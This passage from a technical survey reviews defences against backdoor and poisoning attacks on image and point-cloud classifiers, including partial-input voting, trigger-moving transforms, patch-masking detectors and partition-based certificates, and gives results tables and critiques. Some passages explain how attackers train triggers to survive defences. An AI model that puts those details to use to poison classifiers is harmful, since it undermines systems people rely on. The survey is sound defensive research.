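- a patch, made of the 512 points nearest to an anchor point
- a curve, made by a random walk of 512 steps from neighbour to neighbour, which can revisit points
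- 128 points chosen at random from the whole cloud

They trained one network for each kind of sample, then averaged 12 predictions, four from each network. They also reran PointGuard with 16-point samples. All results in this table use DGCNN on undamaged ModelNet40 objects.

| Input to each prediction | Predictions combined | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cloud | 1 | 92.6% |
| Whole cloud, separately trained networks | 12 | 93.5% |
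| Patches | 4 | 92.8% |
| Curves | 4 | 90.7% |
| 128 random points | 4 | 91.5% |
| Patches, curves and random points | 12 | 93.0% |
| 16 random points (PointGuard) | 1,000 | 89.6% |

The PointGuard classifier labelled 80.5% of individual 16-point samples correctly, and voting raised this to 89.6%. Sixteen points may miss the part that identifies the object, such as a chair's back. If this happens in a minority of samples, the vote corrects it. But if two classes differ only in a small part that most samples miss, the majority will be wrong, however many samples the defence draws. ModelNet40 has several easily confused classes. Levi and Gilboa mention chairs and stools, and also vases, plants and flower pots.

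A classifier trained only on whole clouds does badly on sparse ones, so training matters too. Liu and colleagues substantially improved PointGuard's certified accuracy by training on samples. Zhang and colleagues found that PointCert did best with a classifier trained on hashed groups, less well with an ordinary classifier preceded by a second network that filled in the missing points, and worst with the ordinary classifier alone. Many defenders who receive a finished model have only this last option, because the second network needs point clouds to train on.

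DGCNN lost 3.0 points of clean accuracy with PointGuard in Levi and Gilboa's rerun, compared with an estimated 11 points with CloudFort. The two figures come from different studies, and PointGuard had the advantage of a network trained for its samples. Even so, the figures don't support the view of Lan and colleagues that PointGuard reduces clean accuracy more than CloudFort does.

Voting over partial clouds can raise or lower clean accuracy. Levi and Gilboa tried EPiC with five network designs, and clean accuracy rose for four of them, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. For the fifth, CurveNet, it fell from 93.8% to 92.1%. When they trained with WolfMix, a method that deforms and mixes the training clouds, EPiC lowered clean accuracy for all four networks tested, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

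Some of the gains come simply from combining 12 predictions. An ensemble of 12 DGCNN networks, each classifying whole clouds, was half a point more accurate than EPiC with DGCNN. But with a mixture of three network designs, partial clouds reached 93.8% and whole clouds 93.4%. Each gap is about a dozen test objects or fewer, so neither is strong evidence that one approach is better.

EPiC keeps its accuracy by using large samples, which are the most likely to contain trigger points. If an attacker adds 32 points to a 1,024-point cloud, about 61% of random 16-point samples contain none of them, compared with only 1.5% of 128-point samples. EPiC offers no certificate, and Levi and Gilboa tested it on accidental damage, not on backdoors.

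### From a changed input to a poisoned model

The certificates of PointGuard and PointCert concern changes to the test input, whereas a backdoor begins in the training data. The argument that they protect a backdoored model anyway goes as follows:

1. Once training ends, the backdoored classifier is a fixed function that assigns labels to point clouds.
2. Both certificates hold for any fixed classifier, including one that an attacker has tampered with.
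3. Putting the trigger on an object adds a certain number of points, and a certificate for at least that many additions covers every way of adding them.
4. The vote therefore returns the same label with and without the trigger.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) study attackers who tamper with training code, mostly for image and language models. They observe that a backdoor with a pixel pattern has the same effect as an adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a model nobody has tampered with, but the backdoor attacker must alter the model as well as the input. This comparison supports treating the trigger as a change to the input. They include certified robustness among the better defences against backdoors.

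The argument holds however thoroughly the classifier has learned the trigger, because the worst case already assumes that every group with a trigger point votes for the attacker's target class. For the chair with 250 votes, 32 such groups are not enough to change the prediction.

A certified label can still be wrong, for example if the poisoned classifier gives a clean chair 210 votes for "toilet" and 120 for "chair". The same applies when a defender certifies a cloud that already contains the trigger. If PointCert labels a triggered chair "toilet" and certifies this against 32 deletions, it would still label the chair "toilet" after a trigger of up to 32 points was removed.

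The certified accuracies above come from classifiers trained on clean data, and poisoning could lower them. If a defender trains PointCert's classifier on groups from a poisoned dataset, each poisoned chair labelled "toilet" produces up to 400 groups with that label. At most 32 contain a trigger point, so the rest train the classifier to label ordinary chair points as a toilet. With 15 poisoned clouds among 8,858, as in the attacks by Xiang and colleagues, only about 0.2% of the groups would have a false label. The effect on the votes is probably small, but neither certificate limits it, because neither covers poisoned training data.

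Neither certificate covers triggers that rotate or bend the whole object, because these move nearly every point, far more than the certificates allow. A physical trigger can remove points as well as add them. A ball in front of a pedestrian, for example, hides part of him from the scanner, and every hidden point counts as a deletion. If software centres and rescales the cloud before PointCert hashes it, a few distant added points can change every coordinate and send most points to new groups, so the certificate holds only if the hashing comes first.

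Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe triggers that the attacker never adds, such as a rare car colour. If a point cloud records colour, such a trigger involves most of the points on the car, so a certificate for a few dozen changed points does not protect against it.

Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested their defences only against changes to the test input, so their papers don't show how much poisoning would narrow the vote gaps. They also don't show how often a trigger larger than the certified size would succeed. The worst case may be far too pessimistic, because one trigger point among 25 might not activate a backdoor that the classifier learned from a compact cluster. But a classifier trained on hashed groups would see the trigger as isolated points during training, and might learn to react to a single one.

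## Removing or rearranging regions of an image

Unlike the points in a point cloud, the pixels of an image have fixed positions, so a backdoor can depend on where its trigger appears. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 and ResNet-34, two convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image). Their poisoned training images had a 3 × 3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner. With the square in the same corner at test time, the attack always succeeded. Moving it by two or three pixels, in images 32 pixels wide, reduced the success rate to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them made no difference.

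### Moving the trigger

A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move it by moving everything in the image. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Flip mirrors the image left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels (four here) and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Neither requires training, and the classifier still makes only one prediction per image. Each cell in this table for ResNet-34 gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent.

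| Trigger | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | 94.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 91.4 / 1.5 |
| Faint square | 93.1 / 100 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 90.6 / 1.8 |
| Symmetrical pattern, correct training labels | 93.1 / 98.7 | 92.3 / 98.8 | 89.9 / 4.8 |

Flip lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, but it fails against the symmetrical pattern, which looks the same when flipped. ShrinkPad works against all three triggers and lowers clean accuracy by about three points, or up to four with VGG-19.

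Changes that leave the trigger in place did little to stop the attacks. Li and colleagues added so much random noise that ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell to 36.4%, yet the attack with the solid-square trigger still succeeded every time. When they shifted hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, every attack still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

The order of the training steps may make these triggers look more fragile than they are. Li and colleagues cropped their training images at random, a routine way to add variety, but they did so before stamping the trigger, so it always sat in the same corner. An attacker who only supplies data stamps the images first. If the victim then crops them at random, the trigger's position varies during training, and the network learns to recognise it in several places.

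Attackers can also train a backdoor to survive these defences. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the images during training, the solid square trigger succeeded 100% of the time against both defences. This backdoor also worked on photographs they took of printed images, while the one trained without these changes failed.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) later found ShrinkPad unreliable even against simple triggers. In *Mask and Restore*, they ran it on CIFAR-10 with the same four-pixel setting. It cut the success rate of a white 3 × 3 square to 3.1%, but a coloured square of the same size still succeeded 70.1% of the time. Doubling the padding raised the coloured square's success rate to 88.3%.

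Sensitivity to position can even help an attacker. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into blocks and links a faint trigger in each block and colour channel to a different target class. Separating the triggers this way keeps the backdoors from interfering with one another.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

A defender can make several altered copies of an image and compare the model's predictions on them instead of trusting a single prediction. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) presents such a test for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Their central mechanism, self-attention, lets each patch draw information from every other patch.

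The test works as follows:

1. The defender collects fewer than 1,000 images known to be clean. For each one, the defender makes T copies with some patches missing at random and T copies with the patches in random order.
2. The count F_d is the number of copies with missing patches whose label differs from that of the whole image. F_s is the same count for the shuffled copies.
3. The defender sets a threshold k_d at the 90th percentile of F_d among the clean images, and k_s at the 10th percentile of F_s.
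4. For each new image, the defender repeats the counts and flags the image if F_d > k_d or F_s < k_s.

The two conditions catch different triggers. Suppose a picture of a frog has a trigger in one of its 64 patches, so the classifier labels it "deer". Each copy of the picture loses about six patches, so roughly one copy in eleven loses the trigger and is labelled "frog" again. With 20 copies, the chance that this happens at least once is 86%. A clean picture of a frog usually keeps its label in every copy, so frequent changes suggest a trigger.

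Shuffling the pieces of a clean image scrambles the object and usually changes the model's prediction, but a trigger pattern that covers the whole image survives in every piece. A prediction that stays the same after shuffling therefore suggests a backdoor.

Doan and colleagues tested the detector against a small patch in the style of *BadNets*, using two vision transformers (ViT and DeiT) and three convolutional networks. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and TinyImageNet contains everyday objects and animals in 200 classes. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered images flagged, followed by the percentage of clean images flagged by mistake.

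| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 90.1 / 0.5 | 94.9 / 1.2 | 95.8 / 35.3 |
| DeiT | 91.9 / 3.8 | 93.6 / 2.3 | 95.8 / 35.3 |
| ResNet18 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 93.8 / 10.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 |
| BiT | 90.0 / 12.3 | 93.9 / 7.1 | 98.6 / 57.4 |
| VGG11 | 88.1 / 37.1 | 20.2 / 19.3 | 81.3 / 79.5 |

Doan and colleagues state that false alarms on transformers stay below 3%, but this holds for only three of the six transformer results. The TinyImageNet rates are also much higher than the method should produce, and the researchers do not explain why. Each threshold should flag at most 10% of images like those used to set it, so the two together should flag at most 20%.

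When the trigger blended a faint reflection into the whole image, the detector flagged 84% to 91% of triggered images with ViT, along with 4% to 17% of clean ones.

### Refusing an image or recovering its label

Doan and colleagues' detector flags suspicious images but doesn't identify what they show. That may be enough for a face-recognition door, which can prompt a visitor to look into the camera again, but a car approaching a sign has to identify it.

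Refusing flagged images also lowers the share of clean images that get a correct label. On CIFAR-10, where ViT is 98.9% accurate and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, that share falls by at most half a percentage point. On TinyImageNet, it would fall from 86.5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how many of the false alarms were on images that ViT would have classified correctly.

A defence that recovers labels classifies every input, so it never rejects a clean one. But it alters images before classifying them, which can turn correct predictions into wrong ones. CloudFort combines detection with label recovery by relabelling only the objects it flags. The next two defences alter every image.

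### Blocking the most influential spot

If a trigger decides the prediction, it should be the part of the image that influences the classifier most. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) bases a defence on this idea. The classifier first labels the image. A heatmap, which combines the transformer's attention weights with their effect on the predicted class, then shows which areas contributed most. The defender covers the hottest point with a black square and classifies the image again. This defence needs only two predictions per image, but the defender must have access to the model's internal values.

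This defence was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against an attack that hides its trigger during training. The attacker subtly alters 600 images of the target class, or 0.05% of the dataset, so that the network represents them much like source-class images with the trigger. The poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. At test time, the attacker pastes a 30 × 30 square onto an image of the source class, and the defender covers an area of the same size. The table shows average percentages over ten pairs of classes, before and after the defence.

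| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 → 59.0 | 55.0 → 49.0 |
| ResNet18 | 66.7 → 55.4 | 41.8 → 42.6 |
| ResNet50 | 73.9 → 63.5 | 34.8 → 37.2 |
| ViT-Base | 79.0 → 76.9 | 61.4 → 16.4 |
| PatchConv | 80.3 → 76.0 | 38.4 → 14.4 |
| CaiT | 85.3 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 31.0 |

The first three networks, all convolutional, lost 10 to 13 points of clean accuracy and gained almost no protection, because their heatmaps rarely highlighted the trigger. Three heatmap methods gave similar results on ResNet18. On the other networks, the black square overlapped the trigger much more and the attack success rate fell by more than half.

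The defence also raised the share of triggered images that ViT-Base classified correctly from 21.4% to 66.0%. Another 16.4% were still assigned to the target class, and about 18% received some other wrong label. Without the defence, ViT-Base classified 77.4% of clean images from the same source classes correctly.

On a clean image, the hottest point usually lies on the object itself, so the defence covers the evidence the classifier relied on most. Subramanya and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy minimal. That is fair for ViT-Base, which lost two points, but not for CaiT, which lost 11.

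Black squares of nearly every width tested, from 10 to 70 pixels, reduced the attack success rate on images with a 30-pixel trigger. A square as wide as the trigger worked best. Accuracy on clean source-class images changed little.

### Why transformers tolerate missing patches

Doan and colleagues found that ViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly when almost half the image was missing, while the convolutional networks lost much more. All the networks were pretrained on the same image collection, ImageNet-21k, so a difference in pretraining data can't explain the gap.

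This is probably because the networks combine information differently. In a transformer, any patch can use information from any other, starting at the first layer, so the remaining patches can still contribute evidence about the object when some are missing. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. At the border of a missing patch, it detects an edge that isn't part of the object, and later layers build on this false signal. Doan and colleagues also suggest that convolutional networks base their predictions on smaller regions, so losing one does more harm.

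Architecture doesn't reliably predict the loss in clean accuracy, though. CaiT is a transformer, yet it lost as much from one black square as the convolutional networks did. PatchConv, which Subramanya and colleagues group with the transformers, is a convolutional network that uses attention to combine its features, and it lost only four points. A defender should therefore measure the loss on the model being defended.

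### Masking regions and restoring them

A black square can itself cause misclassification, so Sun and colleagues fill the gaps with plausible content. They use a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images with most of their patches missing. It divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid and can often restore the content when 75% of the 196 patches are hidden. Because a trigger is unrelated to its surroundings, the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce one that is hidden.

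The defence first searches for the trigger. It restores the image 25 times, each time with a different random 75% of the patches hidden, and computes two scores for every patch. One measures how much the restored patch differs from the original. The other is the share of the 25 restorations in which the patch was hidden and the label changed.

A rough calculation shows why the second score needs refinement. Suppose the trigger lies in a single patch, and the label changes whenever that patch is hidden. The trigger's patch then scores 0.75 on average. Any other patch is harmless but still scores about 0.56, because it is also hidden in three quarters of the cases where the label changes. If the trigger spans four patches and all four must be hidden to change the label, the scores drop to 0.32 and 0.24, and the gap narrows.

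The defence therefore runs ten further tests for each score. Each test hides half of the most suspicious patches, favouring adjacent ones because triggers are usually connected. If the label changes, the hidden patches gain 0.05 and the other suspicious patches lose 0.05. If the label doesn't change, the signs are swapped. The defence then averages the two scores, restores the patches with high averages, and classifies the resulting image. In total, the classifier runs about 47 times per image.

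The next table gives results with the larger of two autoencoders, averaged over several small triggers. ImageNet10, ImageNet50 and ImageNet100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with defence | Triggered images classified correctly, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
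| ImageNet10 | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

Sun and colleagues' method loses less than one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which fits their claim that it works "without compromising clean images". On ImageNet100, however, it loses 13 points, or 23 with the smaller autoencoder.

For the two largest subsets, the defended classifier is more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones. This is probably because the defence searches for patches whose removal changes the label, and those patches contain the trigger in a triggered image but the object in a clean one. A test on models without a backdoor supports this explanation. On ImageNet100, the defence reduced such a model's accuracy from 82.7% to 69.8%, and accuracy was no higher on images with the trigger pattern than on the rest, because the pattern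 had no influence on the label.

Part of the loss seems avoidable. When Sun and colleagues used only the label-based score on ImageNet100, clean accuracy was about 73%, about four points higher than with both scores. Recovery of the true label also improved. They included the image-based score because it helps with large and complex triggers, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of trigger to expect.

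PatchCleanser, a defence against adversarial patches, masks the image in two rounds, and its performance against backdoors depends heavily on its decision rule. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the original rule kept clean accuracy at 89.9% but recovered the true label of only 43.9% of triggered images. Changing the rule to take a majority vote when the masked predictions conflict raised recovery to 86.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.6%.

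Mask-and-restore was weaker against an attack that gives every image its own trigger, often an irregular curve in several fragments. With the larger autoencoder, this attack still succeeded 13.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% on GTSRB. Sun and colleagues don't claim to handle triggers that cover the whole image. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can get round test-time defences with triggers that adapt to each input or survive transformations.

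### Mixing and filtering images during training

A defender who controls training can try to stop the backdoor from forming. One method is CutMix, a common way to add variety to training data. It pastes a rectangle from one image over the same area of another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia and colleagues argue that this mixing also protects against backdoors.

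Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to the corner of a frog image and labels it "deer". CutMix pastes a rectangle covering 40% of this image onto a cat image and labels the result 60% "cat" and 40% "deer". If the rectangle includes the corner, the trigger appears with a label that is mostly "cat". If it misses the corner, the new image contains part of a frog and has a partial "deer" label, but no trigger. Both cases make the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class. However, "deer" is still more common among images with the trigger than among others, and CutMix doesn't limit how much of this association the network learns.

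The title's claim about accuracy is plausible, because people already use CutMix to raise accuracy on clean data. However, the comparison depends on the baseline, since adopting CutMix as a defence can improve accuracy and protection only if the defender wasn't already training with it.

Subramanya and colleagues similarly used their black square to cover the most influential area of the training images, so that ViT-Base would learn to classify images without it. Its accuracy on clean source-class images rose from 77.4% to 79.8% without the test-time defence, and from 73.2% to 76.4% with it. The attack success rate under the defence fell from 16.4% to 12.6%. These results are encouraging, but the source classes have only about 500 test images in total, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

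Doan and colleagues used their patch test to clean the training set instead. They trained a model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), removed every training image that the test flagged, and trained again. Because they had no clean images for setting thresholds, they kept an image only if its predicted label never changed when patches were removed and changed every time the patches were shuffled.

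Against the small patch trigger, this reduced attack success to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. Those are roughly the shares of test images in any one class, so the backdoor had practically disappeared. ViT's clean accuracy stayed at 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 86.5% to 85.6% on TinyImageNet. The clean accuracy of BiT, the large convolutional network, fell from 81.0% to 72.3% on TinyImageNet, probably because the filter discarded many clean training images along with the poisoned ones.

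## Splitting the training set among sub-models

A defender who controls training can also leave the poisoned samples in place and limit how many sub-models train on each one. This doesn't require knowing which samples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.

### Why an ordinary ensemble learns the backdoor

Combining several models is a standard way to raise accuracy, but voting only corrects errors that most of the models don't share. If ten networks train on the same poisoned data, all ten can learn to link the trigger to the target class and vote for the wrong label on a triggered input.

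Training each network on a random part of the data gives little protection if the parts are large. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites earlier advice to train each model on a random half of the data. This is good for accuracy, but it lets every poisoned sample reach about half of the ensemble. With the 15 poisoned point clouds that Xiang and colleagues added to ModelNet40, each model would receive seven or eight on average, and the chance of a given model receiving none would be about 1 in 33,000.

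Voting works much better when each model has a different backdoor. Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, trained seven networks to simulate models from seven untrusted suppliers. They trained each network on its own random subset of the training data, after adding a different trigger to 1% of the images in that subset. All seven triggers had the same target class.

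On CIFAR-10, each network assigned between 76% and 100% of images with its own trigger to the target class. A majority vote of the seven networks reduced the average attack success rate to 5.1%, close to the 2.9% for a network trained on clean data. The vote also had a clean accuracy of 83%, compared with 73% to 79% for the individual networks. Averaging the networks' scores instead of counting votes left the attack success rate at 12.0%, probably because a backdoored network gives the target class a very high score when its trigger is present.

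In this experiment, when an image contained one network's trigger, most of the other networks could usually still recognise the object. If all seven networks had been trained on data from one attacker who used one trigger, they would probably all have predicted the target class when shown that trigger.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation uses a hash function to assign each training sample to one of k parts, much as PointCert later did with the points of a single cloud. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, and the remainder after dividing it by k determines the part. The defender trains one sub-model on each part. The sub-models then vote, and a fixed order of the labels settles ties.

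The defender must assign each training sample to a part using only that sample's own values. If the defender instead assigned samples to the parts in rotation, an attacker could change every sub-model by inserting one sample at the front, which would shift all the others along by one part.

Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same sub-model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

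### How many samples it takes to change the vote

Let T be the clean training set and U the poisoned one. The attack size is the number of samples inserted into T plus the number removed from it. Suppose it is at most r.

1. Each inserted or removed sample belongs to one part, so at most r parts differ between T and U.
2. An unchanged part produces the same sub-model, which casts the same vote. At most r votes therefore change.
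3. The winning label c loses at most r votes, and any other label c′ gains at most r.
4. If c had n(c) votes and c′ had n(c′), then c still beats c′ as long as n(c) − r ≥ n(c′) + r + t. Here t is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise.

Rearranging gives the certificate, which is the largest whole number r that satisfies this condition for every other label c′:

r ≤ (n(c) − n(c′) − t) / 2

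Suppose 50 sub-models classify a picture of a frog, with 35 votes for "frog", 10 for "deer" and 5 for other labels. "Frog" leads "deer" by 25 votes, so the certificate covers 12 insertions or removals. At worst, these would leave "frog" ahead by 23 votes to 22, and a thirteenth could reverse the result.

An altered sample counts as a removal and an insertion, so the certificate for the frog covers six altered images.

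A defender never sees the clean training set T, but can compute the certificate from the possibly poisoned set U instead. If the vote gap on U gives a certificate of 12, any training set within 12 insertions or removals of U would produce the same label. This includes T if the attacker made no more than 12 changes.

The proof assumes nothing about how the sub-models learn, so it allows for an attacker controlling a sub-model completely with one poisoned sample, even if the other thousand samples in that part are clean. The certificate is therefore very general but small, since even a unanimous vote of k sub-models can certify at most k/2 changes.

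### Certified accuracy and the number of parts

Dividing the data into more parts raises the k/2 limit but leaves each sub-model with less data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each part contains about 1,000 images if there are 50 parts and about 200 if there are 250. Levine and Feizi measured the largest attack size at which certified accuracy was still at least 50%.

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Clean accuracy | Insertions or removals certified for half the test images |
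|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Handwritten digits are simple enough for a vote to work well even when each sub-model is trained on only about 50 images. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using more parts raises the limit on this measure, but the loss of accuracy outweighs that gain. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 ensemble labels fewer than half of the test images correctly, so it cannot certify half of them against even the smallest attack.

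Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can only change labels. Every sub-model learns from all the images but receives labels only for its own part. The predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images are then guaranteed to withstand up to 392 changed labels. The guarantee holds only if the training images are genuine, so it doesn't cover the usual backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the images.

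### Random subsets instead of separate parts

Bagging, a much older method, trains each sub-model on a random sample of the training data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging also provides a certificate, which covers any mixture of modified, deleted and inserted samples. The paper showed that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. On MNIST, bagging's certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 such changes.

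*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports results for Deep Partition Aggregation that allow a rough comparison with bagging. With the training set split into 1,200 parts, certified accuracy on MNIST was 92.1% against 100 insertions or removals. Modifying an image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so certified accuracy against 100 modified images was lower, at 86.5%. Bagging seems stronger against modifications and about equal against insertions, although differences in the networks may explain part of the gap.

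On CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation did better than methods that use random subsets. Wang and colleagues report that its certified accuracy was 46% against 10 inserted samples and 34% against 20, while the other methods were below 40% and 25%. However, the 46% comes from an ensemble of 50 sub-models and the 34% from one of 250. With 50 sub-models, certified accuracy against 20 samples is only 19%.

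Bagging's certificate, like PointGuard's, has a small probability of error. Each additional random sample in bagging requires training another model, rather than just making one more prediction as in PointGuard.

Random subsets also offer little advantage over separate parts. In an example by Levine and Feizi, each sub-model uses the labels of 50 of 60,000 images, and an attacker has changed 200 labels. At least one changed label would reach 15.4% of the sub-models with random subsets, compared with at most 16.7% with separate parts.

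### Reusing each sample in several sub-models

The certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned sample moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up. Some sub-models already vote for the runner-up, so poisoning them gains the attacker nothing. An attacker can avoid them by poisoning only the parts of the training set whose sub-models vote for the winner.

Finite Aggregation, the method of Wang and colleagues, makes these choices harder. The defender splits the training set into kd parts and trains kd sub-models, each on d of the parts, so that each part is used by d different sub-models. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, each sub-model trains on about 1/k of the data, and each sample is used by 1/k of the sub-models.

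A poisoned sample now affects a fixed group of d sub-models, whose votes the defender knows. In the worst case, all d vote for the runner-up. Each one that had voted for the winner then narrows the gap by two votes, each that had voted for a third label narrows it by one, and each that had already voted for the runner-up leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the frog's votes keep the same proportions when k is 50 and d is 10. The 500 sub-models then cast 350 votes for "frog", 100 for "deer" and 50 for other labels, so "frog" leads "deer" by 250. If every group of ten had 7 votes for "frog", 2 for "deer" and 1 for another label, a poisoned sample could reduce that lead by at most 7 × 2 + 1 = 15. The certificate would then cover 16 samples, up from 12.

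Real groups are less even, and the certificate has to hold even if the attacker poisons the worst groups. The next table shows the improvement Wang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy against 10, 20 and 50 insertions or removals.

| Method | Sub-models | Clean accuracy | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation, k = 50 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
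| Finite Aggregation, k = 50, d = 32 | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, k = 250 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation, k = 250, d = 16 | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

The zeros follow from the limit of k/2, which is 25 when k is 50 and applies to both methods.

Clean accuracy hardly changes, since each sub-model has as much data as before, but training takes more computation. Levine and Feizi needed about 1.5 minutes to train each of their 50 CIFAR-10 sub-models on one graphics processor, or about 75 minutes in total. At that rate, 1,600 sub-models would take about 40 hours. In return, 38% of the test images received a larger certificate, by an average of 1.2 samples.

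### Several splits of the same data

In Deep Partition Aggregation, the number of sub-models determines how much data each one receives. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with hash bagging, which uses several hash functions.

For example, a defender with 50,000 images might want 100 sub-models that train on about 1,000 images each. One hash function divides the whole training set into 50 parts, and a second divides it into 50 different parts. An inserted image lands in one part of each division, so it reaches exactly two of the 100 sub-models.

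Ordinary bagging sets no such limit, because one image may appear in many of the random subsets. If a few images together reach more than half of the sub-models, an attacker who alters them can control every vote. Chen and colleagues use the smallest number of images that can reach this majority as an upper bound on the poisoning that bagging can tolerate.

### One poisoned training set for many inputs

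Certified accuracy is computed separately for each test input, as if the attacker could choose different poisoned samples for each one. But a backdoor attacker who wants the trigger to work on many inputs must choose a single set of poisoned samples for all of them.

An attacker may be able to poison enough samples to change the predicted label of either of two test images, but not both at once. Neither image has a certificate, so certified accuracy on the pair is 0%, even though at least one label will always be correct. Chen and colleagues' collective certificate accounts for this by calculating how many predictions a single poisoned training set could change.

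For ordinary bagging, this means finding the most damaging set of training samples to alter, with a yes-or-no choice for each sample. The time needed to find an exact answer can grow exponentially with the number of test inputs. The researchers therefore divide the inputs into batches, find the worst case for each batch and add up the results. The total never understates the damage, but it may overstate it because the worst cases may require different poisoned samples.

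Wang and colleagues compared individual and collective certificates for the smallest possible attack, the insertion or removal of one training sample. With 50 sub-models on CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation could certify 67.9% of the test images individually, while the collective certificate guaranteed that at least 68.8% would be classified correctly under any one such attack. A collective certificate doesn't identify which predictions are safe, so it is less useful to someone concerned about a particular input.

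### A run-off between the top two labels

A close vote produces a small certificate even when most sub-models score the winner above the runner-up. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a second round of voting. The first round counts the votes as usual and selects the two leading labels. In the second, every sub-model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so sub-models that chose a third label in the first round also count towards the final decision.

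Suppose the 50 sub-models give "frog" 20 votes, "deer" 14 and no other label more than 5. With ordinary voting, the gap of 6 certifies the result against only two or three insertions, depending on how ties are broken. If 13 of the 16 sub-models that chose other labels score "frog" higher than "deer", "frog" wins the run-off by 33 to 17.

An attacker could change this result by making "frog" lose the run-off or by keeping it from reaching the run-off. With seven sub-models corrupted, "frog" would still beat "deer" by at least 26 to 24, and the attacker couldn't lift two other labels above "frog" in the first round. The result therefore withstands any seven insertions, provided that "frog" would beat every other label in a run-off by at least as much as it beats "deer".

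The run-off can use the same sub-models as Deep Partition Aggregation, so it requires no extra training. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the run-off increases the certificates of both Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation.

### When the certificate covers a backdoor

These certificates all compare two training sets while holding the test input fixed. For an image of a frog with a trigger, a certificate guarantees that the ensemble gives the same label whether it was trained on the poisoned or the clean set. That label is therefore right only if the ensemble trained on clean data would recognise the frog despite the trigger. Wang and Feizi explicitly state that the attack must fail when the attacker adds the trigger without poisoning any training data.

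A small sticker on a stop sign usually meets the condition, but one that hides the word "stop" may not. An adversarial patch may not meet it either, because it can fool a model trained on clean data. In these last two cases, the certificate could guarantee a wrong label.

A trigger can reduce accuracy even without poisoning. Heydari and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 network classified 85% of ordinary images correctly, but only 77% of images with one of the seven triggers, some of which covered the whole image. Few of the errors helped the attacker, since the network assigned only 2.9% of the triggered images to the target class.

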